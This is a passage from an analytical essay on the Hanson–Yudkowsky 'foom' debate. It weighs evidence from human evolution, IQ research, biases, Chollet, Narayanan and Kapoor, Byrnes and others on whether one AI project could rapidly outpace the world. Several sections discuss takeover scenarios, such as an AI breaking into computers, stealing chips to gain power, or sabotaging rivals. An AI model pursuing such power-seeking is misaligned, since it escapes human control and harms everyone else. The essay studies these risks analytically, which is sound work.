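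Smaller brains need not have made people much less intelligent. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined studies of living people and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. If that correlation were entirely causal and held across the Holocene, a decrease of one standard deviation in brain volume would have lowered IQ by about 3.6 points. On any of these accounts, human power grew enormously while brains stayed the same size or shrank.

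### Selection on cognitive traits

Skulls can't show whether the brain's wiring improved, but ancient DNA provides some indirect evidence. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest study. It analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and tested whether each genetic variant had steadily become more or less common than migration and chance would predict. It found hundreds of variants under selection, whereas earlier studies of ancient DNA had identified about two dozen at most.

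The researchers also calculated polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people alive today. Over ten thousand years, the score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the one for household income by 1.12. The researchers found no sign of selection on the score for brain volume.

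Such scores capture little of what makes people differ in intelligence, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score does not mean that intelligence rose as much. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* uses variants from a survey of about 270,000 people, and these explain around 5.2% of the variation in intelligence. If the score used by Akbari and colleagues explained the same share, its rise would correspond to about 2.5 IQ points (0.74 × √0.052 × 15). The true gain could be larger, because the variants that the score misses may also have changed. If intelligence had risen by the full 0.74 standard deviations, which is a very generous assumption, the gain would be about 11 points.

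It is also unclear what natural selection was favouring. Intelligence tests and household incomes did not exist in the Neolithic. The variants that raise the three scores overlap heavily with variants that protect against type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism or another trait that shares genes with test performance. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* adds that genetic studies of intelligence measure performance in a western education system. Errors in correcting for migration are a less serious concern. Akbari and colleagues found the same trend for schooling when they took the variants' effects from East Asian studies, though support was weaker when they took them from comparisons within families.

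*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a separate analysis of 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. A genetic score for general cognition rose in that group too, but a score built from language-related variants in some fast-evolving stretches of DNA stayed flat. This suggests that people did not become much better equipped for language, which is one of the most important abilities for passing on knowledge.

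The evidence comes from one region and provides no ranking of living populations. The Anthropology.net article *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* argues that writers who cite such scores to support race science misread them by the standards of the geneticists who developed them.

The dates are the main reason to doubt that selection drove the growth in power. The show notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with the paper's senior author, David Reich, place most of the increase in the cognitive score between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, thousands of years after farming began. The paper finds that selection on the three scores faded towards zero about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland over the last century it ran in the opposite direction. Yet by the usual estimates the world economy has grown nearly a hundredfold since 1820.

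Countries have also become rich much faster than genes can change. South Korea's income per person rose more than tenfold in the two generations after 1960. Korea's population was divided in 1945, and South Koreans are now more than ten times as rich as North Koreans. No plausible genetic change could produce such a gap in that time. Institutions, trade and technical knowledge must therefore account for nearly all of it, which strongly supports Hanson on this point.

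### A constant can't explain a change

A simple formula helps to separate what the Holocene record can reveal from what it can't. It is purely an illustration, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky proposed it. Let

power = B^a × C^b

where B is the quality of people's brains and C is the amount of content they have. The exponents a and b determine how strongly power responds to each.

Suppose B stays at 1 throughout the Holocene while content and power both grow a thousandfold. Then b must be 1. But any value of a would produce the same history up to now, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. If a is 0.1, doubling the quality of brains would multiply power by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. If a is 5, it would multiply power by 32.

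A gardener who keeps her greenhouse at the same temperature and varies only the fertiliser can learn a lot about fertiliser, but not what another five degrees would do, even if fertiliser explains every difference between one year's crop and the next. Likewise, growth with unchanged brains can't show what a change in brains would do. The gardener would also need to know how much fertiliser she had used, and nobody has a good independent measure of how much content humanity had at different times. We can therefore learn less about b from the record than the formula suggests.

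Real brains have changed slightly, but too little to show how large a is. A 5% rise in B would raise power by about 28% if a is 5 and by about 0.5% if a is 0.1. Either effect would be almost impossible to detect while content was growing a thousandfold.

The formula can, however, rule out the idea that slightly better brains did all the work. Imagine that brains improved by 10%, and that this alone produced a two-thousandfold increase in power, about as large as the growth in population since farming began. The exponent a would have to be about 80. Doubling the quality of brains would then multiply power by more than a trillion trillion, which nobody in this debate believes. (IQ points can't be converted into percentages of B, since the scale has no true zero, so the 10% is only a convenient figure.)

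So far, the formula treats brains and content as separate, but people use their brains to produce content. Let the growth rate of content be proportional to B^d, where d determines how much faster a better brain learns and invents. Suppose content doubles every 900 years among people with ordinary brains, as Hanson estimates the farming economy did. It then doubles ten times in 9,000 years, growing 1,024-fold. The table compares this ordinary society with one whose brains are twice as good from the start, keeping b at 1.

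| Direct effect of better brains (a) | Effect on the growth of content (d) | Advantage at the start | Advantage after 9,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.07 times | 1.07 times |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.07 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.07 times | 1,100 times |
| 5 | 0 | 32 times | 32 times |
| 5 | 1 | 32 times | 33,000 times |

The ordinary society has the same history in every row. In the third row, the better-brained society starts with an advantage of only 7% and ends up more than a thousand times as powerful as the ordinary one. An economic historian would be right to attribute nearly all its growth to content, because content is what grew. Yudkowsky could also be right to attribute its lead over the ordinary society to better brains. Much of the argument between him and Hanson comes from treating what caused the growth and what caused the lead as the same question.

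The Holocene shows that human power can grow without better brains. Yudkowsky never denied this, although some talk of intelligence as the source of all human achievement comes close to denying it. The record doesn't show how much a better mind would add, either directly or by learning faster. Hanson can reasonably ask for evidence from anyone who expects a very large effect, but that evidence has to come from comparing minds that differ. We can compare humans with chimpanzees, although they differ in language and culture as well as brains, or compare people with one another.

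### What IQ tests measure

Hanson's summary of the 2011 debate on Overcoming Bias listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful improvements in brain architecture. One was that human mental abilities share a common factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. The same holds for vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and most other mental tests. In a typical set of tests, a single statistical factor accounts for roughly 40 to 50% of the differences among people. If one thing makes people better at every mental task, a designer might be able to find and increase it.

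Hanson suggested three other explanations for the correlation:

- People who are good at different things may tend to marry each other, so that their children inherit both sets of genes. The abilities would then go together even if they had nothing to do with each other in the brain.
- Abilities may help each other. A child who reads well learns more science, for example, and the science gives her more to read about.
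- Brains may differ in some general resource, perhaps in their chemistry, that affects everything they do.

None of these requires a special feature of brain architecture.

Later research makes his second explanation more plausible. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed mathematically that a common factor appears if separate abilities help one another develop, even when no single cause underlies them. The genetic evidence also favours many small differences over one special feature. Akbari and colleagues had to remove hundreds of stretches of DNA from each of their scores for test results, income and schooling before the signs of selection disappeared.

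But Hanson concedes more in his third explanation than he seems to want to. If more of some resource makes a brain better at everything, then general ability can be increased, whether or not anyone calls that resource "architecture". Hanson argues that such an increase wouldn't require a discovery that one team could keep for itself. That matters for whether a takeoff would be local, but it doesn't show that the return to better minds is small.

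Test scores also reflect more than the brain itself. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) found that average scores rose by about 2.8 IQ points a decade between 1909 and 2013, or nearly two standard deviations in total. Genes can't have changed that quickly, so the causes must be environmental, such as schooling, health and smaller families. Better health may improve the brain, but schooling mostly provides content, including habits such as sorting things into abstract categories. People who compare IQ with achievement are therefore partly comparing one kind of learned content with another.

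Individual success is an equally poor measure of power. Tarmo Strenze (2007) combined many long-term studies and found that intelligence correlated only weakly with later income, at about 0.2. But people can earn much less than they contribute. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with the rest going mainly to consumers. So if cleverer people invent more, most of the benefit goes to other people.

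All these comparisons also involve people with the same general kind of brain. They can show what happens when B varies within the human range, but a forecast about a mind well outside that range is an extrapolation.

### Errors in reasoning

Yudkowsky's second argument from human psychology was that people make many specific mistakes when they reason. In the best-known example, published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If human minds have such basic faults, a designer might be able to make a much better thinker by removing them.

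Hanson replied that every mind has to balance accuracy against speed and use of resources. A rule of thumb that fails in a psychologist's puzzle may work well enough in ordinary life and take a fraction of the effort. He doubted that biases do people much harm in typical real decisions. He agreed that future minds would be more reliable because computing will be cheaper, but thought this hardly counted as a new insight into architecture.

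Experiments on how people handle probabilities give him some support. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. About 16% of answers followed the correct reasoning when the problem used percentages, compared with about 46% when it used counts, such as 8 out of every 10 women. Counts improved people's reasoning without any change to their brains, by presenting the information in a form they could use. Better content can therefore fix some apparent faults in architecture, and teaching better methods gives a society part of the benefit that better minds would bring.

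More than half of the answers were still wrong in the easier format. People can also keep only a few items in mind at once, and no notation fully removes that limit. These errors and limits are good evidence that a better thinker than a human is possible, which Hanson accepts, but we can infer little from them about how much more powerful it would be. Scientists already catch many of one another's mistakes by checking and arguing, so nobody knows how much more a scientist who never made such mistakes would achieve.

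### "The Betterness Explosion"

In June 2011, a few days before the Jane Street debate, Hanson published a short parody called "The Betterness Explosion". Everyone wants things to be better, he wrote, and billions of people struggle to make a few things slightly better. Suppose that someone discovered the basics of a general theory of betterness. They could use it to improve their health, wealth and work habits, and above all the theory itself. After several rounds, they could start a better business, win elections or raise a better army, and soon own or rule the world. It would therefore be very important that the first person to discover this theory was nice.

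Hanson meant this to sound silly. "Better" describes whatever people happen to want, and we have little reason to expect one theory to cover better jokes, better sleep and better armies. He suspected that "intelligence" is a similar word. It may simply summarise how well a mind does on many different tasks, and if so, the only way to raise it is to improve at those tasks one by one.

The common factor in IQ tests gives Yudkowsky a weaker answer to this objection than it might seem to, because good things tend to go together in general. Richer people are healthier on average, for instance, and healthier people find it easier to work, but no one infers from this that wealth, health and the ability to work all reflect a single quantity that could be increased.

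The parody is less convincing as an argument that intelligence must be like betterness, because some broad abilities have a common basis. Before the 1930s, people built separate machines to tabulate census returns, predict tides and aim guns. Alan Turing then described a single machine that could carry out any calculation that can be written as a list of steps. "Better at calculating" could have been as loose a summary as "better", but one design turned out to cover an immense range of tasks. Learning might also have such a basis, as Yudkowsky thinks.

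Hanson's objection therefore leaves open the factual question of whether learning to do chemistry well has much in common with learning to do law well. The parody gives us a reason to investigate that question but doesn't answer it. The exponents a and d in the illustration could be large if the two have a lot in common, but they are small if the two have little in common, because a better architecture would then have little to improve.

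### Chollet and the environment

In November 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published an essay called "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He went further than Hanson and argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, a brain is good at solving particular problems in a particular body and environment. He suggested that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus might not survive for more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

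Yudkowsky replied on MIRI's website the following month. He pointed out that the theorem counts every possible world equally, and that nearly all of those worlds are random noise in which nothing can be learned. The real world has regular laws, and a mind that is good at finding regularities can use that skill on many subjects. This refutes Chollet's use of the theorem. The octopus is a better example, but it shows only that a general ability needs some specific equipment before it becomes useful.

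Chollet's other arguments are closer to Hanson's. He held that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. He is surely right that an exceptionally gifted person born ten thousand years ago, with no writing and little to work with, would have accomplished far less than an ordinary engineer does now. But in the two-factor illustration, a gifted forager could be twice as effective as her neighbours and still have very little power, because they all have so little content. We therefore can't judge how much her gifts were worth from how little she accomplished.

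Chollet also claimed that the benefits of a high IQ level off. Someone with an IQ of 130 usually copes with life better than someone with an IQ of 70, he wrote, but he saw no evidence that an IQ of 170 leads to more impact than one of 130. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126. However, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s, found differences even within the top 1% on a mathematics test taken at about thirteen. Children near the top of that group later earned more doctorates and patents and published more research than those near the bottom. Although the study measured mathematical ability rather than IQ, and able students also get better opportunities, this result counts against a ceiling as low as Chollet's.

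Chollet's most interesting argument concerns science, which he described as a system that already improves itself, since scientists use some of their discoveries to improve their instruments and methods. Although the number of scientists and their resources have grown exponentially, he judged that progress has been roughly linear. He thought physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. His explanation was that each new discovery is harder to make and that large groups have trouble coordinating.

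Yudkowsky had suspected much the same about many fields of science in 2013, so the disagreement is less about the facts than about what would happen if the scientists themselves improved. Like the history of farming and industry, the history of science doesn't show what better brains would do, because science added people, money and instruments while brains stayed the same. It is good evidence that adding more scientists of the same quality brings diminishing returns. It is harder to say whether better scientists would bring them too, though if the remaining problems are difficult enough, even a much better mind might make steady rather than explosive progress.

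### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They think writers on superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They point out that modern people differ little biologically from people who lived before advanced technology, but can alter the planet's climate. They suggest that people today are already superintelligent compared with those ancestors, and that they became so through knowledge and tools.

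They infer that people can keep increasing their power this way, including by using AI, and need not fall behind just because their brains stay the same. They also propose that governments and companies focus on stopping capable systems from acquiring power, for example by restricting what an AI system may do without a person's approval.

Their distinction is useful because a brilliant mind with no money, laboratory or permission to act has little power, however fast it thinks. But their historical argument has the same limitation as Hanson's. People became powerful while their brains stayed the same, so that growth didn't require better brains. A much better mind might still gain power faster than people do, especially if it is also better at acquiring money, tools and permission.

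Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument that doesn't depend on human history. They think that human limitations matter a great deal in some tasks, such as chess, but that many others leave little room for a better mind to improve on human performance. They predicted, for instance, that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. This is a claim about how a, the return to better minds, varies from one task to another. Results from AI systems can test it, but the ten-thousand-year history of farming can't.

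A single value of *a* for all human activity is therefore too simple. A player who already makes no mistakes at noughts and crosses gains nothing from a better brain, while chess players could still gain a great deal. Some work is also limited by how long experiments take. A much better mathematician could start producing proofs at once, but a much better medical researcher would still have to wait for clinical trials to finish.

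## What does each reading imply for a single AI project?

Even if a better mind would be enormously powerful, the project that built it might not be the only one to have it. To forecast one AI project's prospects from human history, Hanson and Yudkowsky both need assumptions about how innovations arise and spread. If Hanson is right that most value comes from many small innovations that spread easily, a project that works alone should fall behind. If Yudkowsky is right that a few changes to a mind's design could matter more than all those small innovations, the first project to make them could leave everyone else behind, as long as others can't adopt them.

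### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool relies on tools that help people make other tools. In his posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, C helps improve D, and D helps improve A, so the whole set can improve together. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ended quickly, and that at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's investors are betting that it will start another one and keep it private.

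The closest real case Hanson knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would quickly improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood unusually early what computers could do, and he led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

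Hanson doubted that it would have helped Engelbart much to travel forward in time and see a demonstration of modern software. Besides a few important ideas, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A modern word processor, for example, contains years of fixes for problems that nobody noticed until people tried to write with it.

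Yudkowsky said Engelbart failed because too little of the improvement went into making further improvements, which was much the same explanation he gave for the limits of the mouse. He asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from the two earlier cases in which something did take over the world, evidently meaning the first living things and the first humans.

Engelbart's laboratory is good evidence that an early lead in a very useful technology isn't enough to dominate an economy. It is weaker evidence about a secretive project, because Engelbart demonstrated his inventions in public and other people could build on them.

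In 2010 Hanson extended his comparison between minds and cities with a parody of the intelligence explosion. He estimated that the New York area accounted for over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002, although the figures he cites give about 27%. The city's layout dates largely from the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. He imagined that some very clever people discovered a deep theory of cities and could use it to design a city so good that everyone wanted to move there. Each improvement would make the others more valuable, and the designers could spend their trillions on better theories and eventually on a war machine.

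Hanson thinks nobody worries about this because nobody expects such a theory. He thinks that cities work well mostly because people have got "lots of details right", and that minds have too many interdependent parts to redesign all at once.

A weakness of the comparison is that a new city has to attract residents, and a new AI has no equivalent problem. People value New York partly because so many others already live there, so a new city would struggle to attract its first residents however well it was planned. The comparison therefore supports Hanson only if minds, like cities, depend on a great mass of detail, which Yudkowsky doubts.

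### Lumps and leaks

Hanson also listed the conditions that determine how far an industry's best firm gets ahead of the others. One is lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large insights rather than many small ones.

A hypothetical example shows why lumpiness matters. Suppose many teams each attempt 100 small improvements worth one point apiece, with an even chance of success on each. The average team scores 50, and about seven teams in ten score between 45 and 55. Now suppose there is only one possible improvement, worth 100 points, and each team has an even chance of finding it. The average is still 50, but half the teams score 100 and the rest score zero.

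Yudkowsky's guess of about ten remaining insights falls between these cases. If each is worth ten points and a team has an even chance of finding each one, about two thirds of teams score between 40 and 60. That spread is noticeable but too small for one team to dominate the world. With ten insights, a team would pull far ahead only if each one made the next easier to find, which Yudkowsky expects when an AI applies them to itself.

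Hanson expected smaller gaps between firms that buy from one another, own shares in one another or use the same technical standards. If a leading firm needs a supplier's parts, the supplier shares in its success. Yudkowsky accepted these points but added that gaps would tend to be larger between competitors with very different designs. He also thought that people share less when they are racing for a single great prize than when they expect steady returns.

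In Hanson's reading of history, the advantage of moving first has shrunk over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Humans left other apes far behind, but the first farmers and the first industrial countries gained much less over their rivals. Britain industrialised first, yet by 1913 both the United States and Germany produced more steel. Hanson attributes the change mainly to leakage, the spread of an innovation from its inventor to others through copying, trade, publication or staff moves. He thought this was a good sign for the future.

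But the rivals changed too, from other species to people with the same kind of brain as the leaders. The history may show only that copying works well between similar minds, not that copying keeps getting easier. To apply this history to AI, we need to know whether rival projects will be as similar as neighbouring farmers or as different as separate species.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described what an isolated project would have to achieve. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The team would have to make the kind of discoveries Hanson had described in 2011 and keep them secret for long enough, and its AI might win by stealing resources as well as by innovating. Hanson compared this to the plot of a supervillain comic book.

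He followed this with fifteen brief arguments, several of them about research. He thinks that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, that research is not vastly underfunded, and that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work. If he is right, a very intelligent AI that stays in its laboratory has no especially fast way to get rich. But a reader complained that Hanson's sources were much less conclusive than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

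### Can rivals install the improvements?

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that people can't install an AI's improvements in their own brains. He wrote that in an economy of self-improving AIs, humans would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology.

He didn't think trade would save them, for much the same reason humans don't trade ideas with chimpanzees. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than a human might spend the equivalent of a year explaining an idea, then wait for an answer that was probably wrong.

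This argument is about AIs leaving humans behind. For one AI to leave the others behind too, its improvements must be hard for them to adopt. Yudkowsky thought they would be. If two AIs running the same program both see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of an apple and learns other things in terms of it, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble sharing what they learn. In 2008, the author of a chess program could get a database of past games, but could not buy a ready-made understanding of chess to add to the program.

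Yudkowsky then considered AIs sophisticated enough to understand and adapt one another's improvements. He argued that such AIs could do AI research themselves, so one of them should have begun improving itself rapidly before a community of them existed. This argument holds only if one project reaches that level well before the others and then improves quickly. If several projects reach it within a few weeks of each other, they may be able to trade improvements after all.

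He also doubted that developers would build a wide range of specialised AIs that had to trade with one another. He thought human-like skill at biological research, for example, would require most of the abilities needed for other jobs. An AI with only that skill would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers.

Yudkowsky gave one example of how a slow project might suddenly speed up. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make all the improvements it has planned. It then rents or breaks into enough computers to have ten thousand times as much computing power. If this makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements would still take five years. That would give rivals plenty of time, and they could rent computers too. To pull far ahead, the AI would have to use its early improvements to make later ones much faster, which Yudkowsky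 expected it to do.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was generalising from an immature field. New technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms, such as steam and petrol cars, before most producers settle on a few. Once producers share standards, they can use one another's improvements. Hanson thought academic AI researchers neglected compatibility because they wanted to publish papers, while commercial programmers cared much more about it. So even if humans couldn't install an AI's improvements, other AIs could. Yudkowsky conceded that AIs with the same design might pass on what they had learned "with a fair amount of work", and that some general methods would be worth selling.

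A simpler way to copy an AI is to steal its files and run the whole program on other computers, which doesn't require translating its concepts into another design. No chimpanzee could acquire a human brain this way, so the comparison with chimpanzees fits biological humans better than it fits rival AI projects. However, good security could keep the files out of rivals' hands for a long time.

### How large would the lead be?

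In November 2008 Hanson said that he found the speed of the takeoff the hardest part to believe. He wrote that the main issues came from an AI growing too fast for rival teams to catch up or the world to react. A simple formula, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky proposed, illustrates why this speed matters.

Suppose a leading project doubles its ability every T weeks, and its rivals copy everything it does L weeks later. Measured from the same starting point, the leader's ability after t weeks is 2^(t/T) and a rival's is 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives

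lead = 2^(L/T)

The table shows the lead when rivals are always 17 weeks, or about four months, behind.

| Leader's doubling time (T) | Lead over a rival 17 weeks behind |
|---|---|
| 16 years | 1.01 times |
| 52 weeks | 1.25 times |
| 17 weeks | 2 times |
| 4 weeks | 19 times |
| 1 week | about 131,000 times |

A project's lead depends on the ratio of the copying lag to the time its ability takes to double. A four-month lag hardly matters if ability doubles once a year, but it gives the project a huge lead if ability doubles every week.

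This is a problem for Hanson, because he expects the economy to double every week to month in the next growth mode. If AI abilities grew at that rate and copying still took 17 weeks, the leader would be between about 15 and 131,000 times as capable as its rivals. His argument therefore needs copying to speed up too. It might, since rivals would have fast AI systems to help them study the leader's products and improve their own. If the lag fell to one week, a leader whose abilities doubled every week would be only twice as capable as its rivals.

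A lead over each rival is also not the same as outgrowing the rest of the world combined. Suppose a hundred equal rivals are all 17 weeks behind. The leader is more capable than all of them together only if its lead is more than a hundredfold, which requires a doubling time of less than about 2.6 weeks. With a doubling time of 52 weeks, it would have little more than 1% of the total. (Adding up abilities like this is crude, since a hundred poor mathematicians may not equal one good one.)

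If rivals can't copy at all, a project doesn't need such rapid growth to pull far ahead. If two projects start level and learn nothing from each other, and one doubles its ability every ten weeks while the other takes twenty, the first will be about six times as capable as the second after a year and about 37 times as capable after two. Its lead will keep increasing as long as it grows faster. Humans left chimpanzees behind in this way, even though the human foraging population took about a quarter of a million years to double.

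The formula leaves out a good deal:

- Growth may speed up or run into limits, so the doubling time may not stay the same.
- Rivals may copy only part of what the leader does, or make discoveries of their own.
- A rival with twice as many computers could overtake a leader that was only 1.25 times as capable.
- A leader that sells its product gives its customers some of the benefit, and may learn from how they use it.
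- A more capable AI may still have to wait for factories or experiments before it gains much power.
- The leader might sabotage its rivals, and governments might stop the leader.

Some of these would shrink the lead and others would extend it. But people can estimate the lag by comparing when different developers reach the same level of performance. It is much harder to estimate the power of a mind design that nobody has discovered.

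### A new design from a small team

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, defends a scenario close to Yudkowsky's. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and that a small group could turn it into a superintelligence with little warning. He doesn't expect superintelligence to come from large language models, which learn mostly by imitating human text.

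Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system with about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. A person can learn to operate a new kind of robot within hours, without anyone redesigning her brain. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn new jobs the same way.

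He guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about as much computing power as a single gaming graphics card. He also thinks that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, researchers would need 0 to 30 person-years of work to turn it into a superintelligence. By his account, the forecasting scenario AI 2027 puts the same step at millions of person-years. He expects the step to take between zero and two calendar years.

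Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't think recursive self-improvement is necessary for a sudden takeoff. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of progress is the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will turn out to be low, whereas people who expect large language models to take off quickly usually think AI will supply vastly more effort. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will already be excellent at nearly everything else, so further self-improvement would only shorten an already short takeoff.

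The cortex is strong evidence that some physical learning system can acquire all these skills, but weaker evidence that a small team could quickly get such results from one. People with much the same brain design spent most of the last 300,000 years foraging, and producing a rocket took a very large number of them learning from one another. Byrnes could reply that an AI might run much faster and in many copies, but then its success would depend on its speed and the number of copies as well as on the simple core.

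Byrnes's low estimate of the computing power also makes it harder to predict a single winner. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to use the method once it is known. He expects the crucial research to come from people who experiment with small models and publish the results. Rivals might therefore copy the leader very quickly. Byrnes thinks the first AI could still stay ahead by using its power to gain more, for example by stealing chips and using them to steal others. But this is a separate assumption, and he gives less support for it than for his claim that progress will be sudden.

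A commenter on the post argues that a weaker version of the new AI would come first. If the finished version can run on a gaming card, a version a thousand times less efficient could run in a large data centre. Developers could also combine this earlier version with language models. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate much of AI research with a larger, clumsier system more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

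Byrnes had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance. He wrote that anyone who expects a slow transition should be able to name what would keep an impressive AI from becoming superintelligent, and that he couldn't think of anything. He compared the new AI to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human examples. Getting it to the level of a skilled human was hard, he argued, but getting it far beyond that took little extra work. The commenter thought the slow step would be making the AI's algorithms as efficient as the brain's. The commenter estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to get from skilled to strongly superhuman play, and noted that chess and Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range.

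In the LessWrong discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, another reader pointed out that several newer designs perform only about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models. The reader inferred that most gains come from scale, not better architecture. Someone else replied that all these designs might share a limitation that a different approach would avoid. Either explanation fits the evidence. A third reader thought Byrnes based his claim that a small, little-known group would suddenly reach superintelligence only on intuition. This is mostly fair, since he presents his figures as guesses and defends his computing estimate in another post.

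In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes addressed the claim that language models have improved through a long series of small advances, which would support Hanson's view of innovation. He thinks people exaggerate this somewhat. To the extent it's true, he attributes it to language models' heavy reliance on data and computing power, which he doesn't expect a brain-like AI to share. If he is right, Hanson can't safely use the progress of language models to predict how lumpy the next kind of AI will be.

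### An explosion made of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take a position much closer to Hanson's. They call the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own). Like Hanson, they compare the growth of intelligence to that of a city.

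They base this partly on history. In their view, each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit that could think better than its members, rather than upgrading individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge that no one could have worked out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let large groups coordinate over longer periods. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't need to understand what the accounts did for the whole economy.

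This describes farming and industry well but human origins poorly, because hominid brains roughly tripled in size. Evans and colleagues cite research linking primate intelligence to the size of social groups. That research supports the importance of social life, but it is compatible with Henrich's view that social life and better brains developed together.

Their other evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 often wrote something like a debate, with questions and checks from different perspectives. Encouraging this kind of conversation made the models more accurate on hard problems. Developers had rewarded correct answers and had not trained the models to produce these debates.

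Yudkowsky doubted that groups think better than individuals. He argued in 2008 that a thousand scientists who had between them read every paper in a field would not equal one scientist who had read them all and could connect them in her own mind. He wrote that if splitting a mind were more efficient, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. The debates inside reasoning models count somewhat against him, since they suggest that one system can benefit from dividing its thinking into different perspectives. But those perspectives share a single model and a single record of the conversation, so they don't have the communication problems that he thought made groups of people inefficient.

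Even if intelligence works best as a society, one company could own the whole society. Evans and his co-authors describe an agent that makes copies of itself, gives each copy part of a problem and combines the results. A firm could run a billion such agents in its own data centres, let them share everything they learned and keep that knowledge from its competitors. Hanson's conclusion holds only if the cooperating minds belong to many owners, who can copy the leader or trade with it before it gets too far ahead.

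## Could an AI quickly acquire what civilization knows?

A chemistry student can learn in a few years what chemists took two centuries to discover, because reading a result takes far less work than finding it. If an AI could also learn quickly from existing knowledge, Hanson could be right that human power comes mainly from content and still be wrong about takeoff. A new AI with a clever design and no content would start a long way behind everyone else, but it wouldn't be held back for long if it could learn most of that content in a month.

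At Jane Street, Hanson said that a firm's employees are useful because they have learned particular jobs, not only because they are clever. Yudkowsky replied that showing that a mind needs content isn't enough, because Hanson also has to assume that there is "no master trick" for learning or producing it (transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky). Yudkowsky thought science might be such a trick, since chemists and biologists use the same experimental method. He also mentioned revising beliefs by Bayes's theorem, though he admitted that a mind could only approximate this because the full calculation takes too much computing.

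Anyone can use civilization's recorded knowledge, so a better way of learning from it would favour a single project only while its rivals lacked that method. An audience member remarked that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast store of linked knowledge. Hanson replied that the speed of leaks wasn't the issue. He thought a team's lead depended on whether one insight mattered or many, because if many mattered, its rivals would have some of them too.

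### Cyc and the content bottleneck

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about how to get knowledge into a machine. Their example was Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team wrote down common sense by hand, as statements in a logical language.

Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. He wanted people to enter knowledge into a program until it knew enough to ask good questions, read and learn for itself. In 1993 he and his colleague Ramanathan Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck in AI. They thought researchers could get only so far by adjusting architecture, implementation and representation.

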